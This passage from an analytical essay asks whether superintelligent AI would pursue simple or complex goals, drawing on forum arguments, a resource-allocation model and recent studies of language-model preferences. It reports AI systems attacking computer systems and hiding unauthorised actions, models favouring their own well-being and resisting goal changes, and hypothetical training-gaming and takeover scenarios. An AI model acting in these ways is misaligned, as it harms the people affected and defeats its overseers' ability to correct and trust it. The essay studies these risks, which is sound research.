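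That still wouldn't mean that intelligent minds had more goals, and some of Taylor's examples suggest the opposite. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap until they have their original fruit back and less money. She expects intelligent agents to remove such inconsistencies. They might still care about many things, but they would weigh them on a single scale, which would make them less like us and more like Graves's factory builder.

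### Would competition eliminate simple goals?

In April 2026, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace went further than Taylor by arguing that these changes have a direction. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (lumpenspace, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, draws on the philosopher Nick Land. It grants that a paperclip maximizer could exist and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, but denies that we should expect a reflective, self-improving intelligence to keep a "semantically thin" goal that emerged in training.

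Its argument is that keeping a simple goal would take a machine extra work. To go on making paperclips as its understanding of physics changed, the machine would have to keep translating between its latest theory of matter and a human-scale idea of bent wire. It would also have to resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that pursued capability directly. In a ruthless competition, this extra work might be enough to make it lose to agents that valued intelligence for its own sake. Paul Christiano had made a similar point in the comments on Arbital, suggesting that systems that simply want to reproduce and expand their influence might have a fundamental advantage.

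Yudkowsky's reply to the critic who thought a mind needs curiosity also applies here, since a paperclip maximizer could study physics to make more paperclips. Lumpenspace accepts this but says the machine's motives still might not survive reflection, new concepts and unexpected problems, and cites humans as evidence. Evolution gave us drives that helped our ancestors reproduce, and we now use birth control, build monasteries and ruin our lives over chess. These examples support Cegłowski to some extent, since they show motives becoming more varied when intelligent beings act on them. But humans had many drives to begin with, so our history is weak evidence about what would happen to a mind with only one.

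The essay lists five findings that would count against its view:

- Increasingly capable models perfectly preserve their literal training targets while their understanding of the world changes a lot.
- Self-modifying systems protect arbitrary goals that they inherited, without drifting toward keeping more options open.
- Agents that pursue intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments.
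- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in humans or AIs.
- One system locks in a thin goal before competition can affect it.

Researchers could use simulations to study the contest between narrow and intelligence-seeking agents. The lock-in scenario is a much less useful test, because by the time it happened it would be too late to act on the result. Lumpenspace says only that lock-in would make the view less comforting, even if the view were true in the long run.

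The best objection to the essay is that a machine with a simple goal might need to win only once, rather than survive endless competition, and then become a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. The essay itself calls this scenario "the real crux". Lumpenspace replies that a singleton would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate threats that it couldn't fully model. But it could need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer could treat intelligence as a tool, and without rivals, the extra work of translating its goal wouldn't put it at a competitive disadvantage.

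A commenter suggested that becoming a singleton might not be very hard. The essay's author replied by citing Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds and later declined. But those empires were made up of people with competing interests, and a machine made of identical copies might not have the same weakness.

Other commenters questioned whether the essay addressed the right claim. One pointed out that both weak and strong orthogonality concern the minds that someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, even in a universe without competitors. This commenter thought it obvious that competition would favor some goals over others. That is a fair complaint about the essay's title, but the essay's argument could still weaken the likelihood claim, which is the one that matters for reading (b).

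Some commenters doubted that competition favors intelligence. Thinking uses energy, so selection works against intelligence unless its benefits outweigh the energy it uses. Ants do very well with little intelligence. One commenter imagined "locusts", barely intelligent probes that spread through space and consume whatever they find. One reply defending the essay was that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

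Even if the essay is right about competition, it doesn't show that intelligent machines would have the motives Cegłowski had in mind. Lumpenspace expects motives to become more abstract and sensitive to context, but also expects the winners to direct more and more of their behavior toward greater intelligence. A machine that valued greater intelligence above everything else could be as single-minded as a paperclip maximizer. The argument gives no reason to think it would want to write poems, and lumpenspace says explicitly that the machine might not care whether we survive.

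### Could intelligence make goals simpler?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, sets out an argument that greater intelligence would lead to simpler goals. He presents it as a version of Yudkowsky's reasoning, without saying that he endorses it. It starts from the idea that intelligence involves finding patterns, which let a mind replace many details with a short rule. More intelligent minds should therefore represent the world in a more compressed form. A mind also has to represent its goals, so greater intelligence might compress those too.

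Ngo suggests that the simplest goals are those an agent can evaluate by adding up many small parts, with few limits on where the goals apply. An agent that wants as many copies as possible of some pattern in one room needs a definition of a room that covers all the awkward cases. If it wants copies everywhere it could ever reach, it avoids that problem. A mind that moved toward such goals might end up filling the universe with "squiggles", Yudkowsky's later name for tiny patterns as worthless to us as endless paperclips.

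Ngo finds a human parallel in utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize welfare. Some utilitarians think welfare consists of a list of goods, others think it is the satisfaction of preferences, and hedonists think it is only pleasure. The hedonist theory is simpler, but it leaves out much of what people care about. An extreme hedonist might want to fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, which is close to wanting squiggles.

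Training might not prevent this, even though developers would penalize a machine for making squiggles. A machine that understood its situation might behave well during training so that people would trust it later. Its behavior would then depend very little on its final goal, so training would do little to correct that goal. Any general pressure toward simplicity would still affect the goal.

One commenter objected that a shorter description doesn't make a goal simpler. Suppose a machine's goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10, and it then learns the concept of an even number. It can now describe its goal more briefly, but the goal is the same. Ngo replied with the example of someone who wants to reach the edge of the Earth and learns that there isn't one. To keep exactly the same goal, they would have to imagine a world with different physics. They would more naturally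 adopt a simple replacement, such as going into space. The two examples are compatible if compression may change a goal only when the old concepts no longer work.

Ngo has raised objections of his own. A park ranger who learns evolutionary theory doesn't forget the facts about the animals in the park, because they are still useful. The theory organizes the ranger's knowledge without reducing it. Ngo therefore weakened his premise to say that intelligence makes a mind's representations more systematic, with a few principles at the top. He also thinks that AIs would resist having their goals simplified, even if resisting left them somewhat less intelligent, because the change would harm the goals they already had. If so, goal-content integrity would protect complex motives.

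Another commenter gave what may be the best evidence for reading (b). A dog seems to have more complex goals than a paramecium, a single-celled organism, and a person seems to have more complex goals than a dog. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most of us couldn't state. A trend across several species is stronger evidence than the example of humans alone. But evolution produced all of these species, and some of the extra goals may be instrumental. Tao's wish to prove a particular theorem might come from a much more general desire to understand things.

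In the discussion of Ngo's argument, Yudkowsky estimated that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. He said he had never considered the question before and could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. He also said it wouldn't shock him if their goals were far more complicated than ours, since training might produce many preferences and some might survive reflection. His estimate is easily compatible with reading (b), but it doesn't amount to agreement with Cegłowski, because squiggles aren't the only simple goal.

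## Would complex motives make a superintelligence safer?

One reading of Cegłowski's argument is that complex motives would leave a superintelligence distracted and harmless. MIRI accepts that an AI could have complex goals, or goals that shift with circumstances as ours seem to, but adds that this "doesn't imply that you'll have humane goals". An AI with many goals can lack concern for people as easily as an AI with few.

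### Dividing resources among many goals

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose a superintelligence has several final goals and controls an amount of resources R. It gives goal i a weight w_i, and using x_i resources on that goal fulfills it to the degree √x_i, so each extra unit of resources achieves less than the one before. The superintelligence divides R among its goals to maximize the sum of w_i√x_i.

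At the best division, it can't gain by moving a little from one goal to another, so an extra unit must be worth the same everywhere. An extra unit spent on goal i is worth w_i/(2√x_i). That is equal across goals only if √x_i is proportional to w_i, which gives:

x_i = R · w_i² / Σw_j²

- If the machine has ten goals of weight 1 and none of them is human welfare, each goal gets 10% of R and people get nothing.
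- If it also cares about human welfare with weight 0.1, people get 0.01/10.01, or about 0.1% of R.

Making the machine's motives more complex can leave people worse off. Human welfare would get about 1% of R if the machine had one other goal instead of ten, and about 0.01% if it had a hundred other goals.

Even 0.1% could be plenty, because a thousandth of the Sun's output is about two million times the energy that reaches the Earth. A machine that cared about us only slightly could therefore keep everyone comfortable with very little effect on its other goals. But its idea of human welfare would have to be roughly the same as ours. The formula also covers only how the machine uses R, and people might not survive while it acquires R.

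The result is much worse if returns are linear, so that the hundredth unit spent on a goal achieves as much as the first. The machine then maximizes the sum of w_i·x_i by spending everything on the goals with the highest weight. Any split of R among the ten main goals would be equally good, but human welfare would get nothing, even if its weight were 0.99. The machine would then treat us much as a paperclip maximizer would, even though our welfare is one of its eleven final goals.

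Cegłowski's machine is harmless because it is too busy with poems and arguments to take over the universe. People have to choose between projects because each of us has one body and a limited number of hours. A machine that could copy itself onto more hardware, as MIRI expects, could put a copy to work on each project. If it had ten goals, energy and computing power would help with all of them, so each goal would give it a reason to acquire more of both.

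### Do current models have coherent preferences?

Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers have tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for circular preferences, like those of the fruit trader in Taylor's example. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%.

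The researchers also gave each outcome a score, or utility, to predict which of two outcomes a model would choose. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

Coherent preferences can still be complex. A model that ranks hundreds of unrelated outcomes on one scale resembles the machine with ten goals more than a paperclip maximizer, so these results are compatible with reading (b), that a complex mind is unlikely to have a simple final goal. They fit less well with reading (c), because a mind that weighs all its wants consistently is less likely to be hindered by conflicts among them.

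Some of the preferences were also not very humane. The scores implied that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were more averse to futures in which their preferences had reversed, as goal-content integrity would predict. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that today's models resist such changes.

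Critics have faulted their method for forcing the models to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found the same problem more widely. It let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended, and they did so in 48% to 100% of cases, varying by model.

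The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o has no preference either. Developers train models to treat people equally, so GPT-4o may have learned that "No preference" is the acceptable answer, even if it would favor some people when forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny such a preference if asked outright. Forced choices do matter, since a doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients can't choose the midpoint of a scale. But a slight preference that appears only when a model is forced to choose is weak evidence of a final goal.

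Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of the outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between every version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so its rate of choosing A should never fall as A gets better. On average, this held for only 59.5% of the sequences. The models could identify which versions were better, since they picked the better of two versions of the same outcome 97% of the time.

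Nor did larger models always do better. These are the pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one small dip in a sequence of seven makes the whole sequence fail. Most failures were departures from a clear upward trend. Ajavi and colleagues also warn that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Their results make it doubtful that coherence simply grows with scale, but the gains from reasoning suggest that a machine that thought longer might have more orderly preferences.

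### Do those preferences motivate anything?

A model may pick A over B in a questionnaire without working harder to bring A about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first ranked the preferences of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of choices that weren't used to make them. Then they asked each model to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes near the top of that model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom.

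Other models judged the entries without knowing what the prize was. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. When the models were directly urged to try hard, their entries beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better.

One possible explanation is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. People don't try harder for a prize they think is fictional. However, entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached, so the promised consequences could affect the quality of their work. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop might be a trained reaction rather than a sign that the models took the promise seriously.

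Zhou and Ackerman show that a model can rank outcomes consistently without treating them as goals in its work. This weakens the alarming interpretation of GPT-4o's exchange rates. It also weakens any attempt to cite those rankings in support of Cegłowski, since a model with many consistent preferences may not have many motives.

### Steady pursuit of a wrong goal, or a mess?

If a powerful AI does something its makers didn't intend, it might be pursuing the wrong goal or it might just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

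error = bias² + variance

Bias is consistent error, such as a model answering B every time when the correct answer is A. Variance is inconsistent error, such as a model that switches between B, C and D. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This wasn't only because harder questions take longer. When the researchers compared long and short answers to the same question, the long ones were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

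Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, a trend that Hägele and colleagues call noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

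Here, "more incoherent" means that variance makes up a larger share of a model's error. Suppose a model's total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, while the part due to variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Its incoherence has doubled from 25% to 50%, even though the model is now more accurate and less erratic.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Of these experiments, theirs comes closest to showing Cegłowski's distracted machine, but it doesn't support his explanation, because a model that gives three different answers to a physics question doesn't have three competing motives. Accidents can also kill many people, especially if the AI causing them is much more powerful than we are.

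The study also provides little evidence about final goals. Its main measurements need tasks with a known target, such as the right answer to a question or code that passes its tests, and we can't infer a model's goals from a wrong answer in chemistry. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks matched what developers intended. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. Many people who fear a misaligned superintelligence have this case in mind.

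Incoherence may also be fixable. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, without changing the bias. That method won't work for actions that can't be undone, but developers have a strong commercial reason to find others, since customers don't want an erratic product. If they succeed, the remaining consistent errors will matter more.

### Shaping a model's character

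The resource example suggests an obvious precaution, training the machine to care about people. Developers already try this, with limited success. Jack Lindsey works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its Claude models. In December 2026, he wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026).

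OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives a similar result for one method, adding documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs partway through training. In realistic tests of chat and agent work, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs.

Such findings have at least two possible interpretations. A model might have no general goals for the training to change, only many habits tied to particular situations, or it might have general goals that the training didn't reach. We can't tell which is true from behavior in a few contexts, and either would make it harder to give a model a reliable concern for human welfare. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so however complex their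 motives are, that complexity didn't prevent this behavior.

### Complicated and still dangerous

Several people who know this kind of evidence well, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agree with something like reading (b) and reject reading (c). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) objects to the assumption that AI models must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says his company's researchers have found them to be "vastly more psychologically complex", with a wide range of humanlike motivations inherited from training. Like Cegłowski, he dislikes quasi-religious thinking about AI risk.

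But Amodei doesn't conclude that complex models are harmless. He warns of serious risks from AI in the same essay, and eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Loss of control over AI systems is one of the risks he lists there.

Harlan Stewart of MIRI was among the critics of Amodei's January essay. One criticism was that Amodei had attacked a straw man, though a commenter on the LessWrong post *on the adolescence of technology* called that accusation false. The criticism has some merit if Amodei meant that the case for AI risk needs a machine with one narrow goal. Bostrom's companion claim about gathering resources applies to an agent with fifty goals as well as to an agent with one, and Yudkowsky had already said that a superintelligence's goals might be far more complicated than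 ours. Still, the paperclip maximizer has been the standard example for so long that many readers probably imagine the danger that way, and Amodei's point is a useful correction for them.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, argue the opposite of Cegłowski's view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect current methods to produce AIs with a complex mix of strange, inhuman drives that happen to score well in training. They think those drives would lead to catastrophe in a much more powerful system. The complexity is part of what worries them, because nobody would have chosen the drives or could predict where they would lead.

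Their case depends partly on the idea that human values are fragile. If a machine pushes hard enough toward goals that are even slightly wrong, the result may contain almost nothing we value. In the linear version of the resource example, for instance, a goal weighted just below the highest gets nothing.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who reviewed the book's argument shortly before he joined Anthropic, accepts much of this for machines that try to steer the long-term future. He thinks we should instead build machines that follow instructions safely, and that these most need a strong reluctance to deceive people, resist being shut down or seize power. This reluctance applies to actions rather than outcomes. In the resource example, a machine with this reluctance would never take R, so the weight it gave to human welfare would matter much less.

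Carlsmith argues that such a machine needn't be very humanlike. Programs that recognize images make mistakes no person would make, but they can still be reliable enough to use. He also thinks AIs may be less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Evolution couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. A language model learns what people mean by honesty and harm early in its training, so those concepts can shape its motives.

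This is a better argument for safety than Cegłowski's, because it identifies which motives would help. But it has weaknesses, some of which Carlsmith acknowledges. A machine with long-term aims might look for a harmful plan that its scruples didn't rule out, and strange motives would make its behavior harder to predict in new situations. Carlsmith calls relying on the restraint of alien minds smarter than us "extremely dangerous", though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

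Much of Carlsmith's hope comes from how well good behavior has carried over to new situations so far. Lindsey's remark is evidence against that, and it comes from inside the company whose models Carlsmith might most naturally cite. Both could be right, since a model can behave well in most new situations even if particular attempts to improve its character have only local effects. But developers could not safely have tested how a machine would behave when it had the opportunity to seize power.

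Today's models may also be a poor guide to later ones. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that we should expect future systems to be more ruthless than current language models. A change in training could cause this. Language models start by learning to predict human writing, and may pick up some human scruples from it. A system that learned mostly by trying actions and repeating whatever worked would have less opportunity to acquire them. It would also have been rewarded for working toward outcomes, so Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models don't try harder for the outcomes they prefer might not apply to it.
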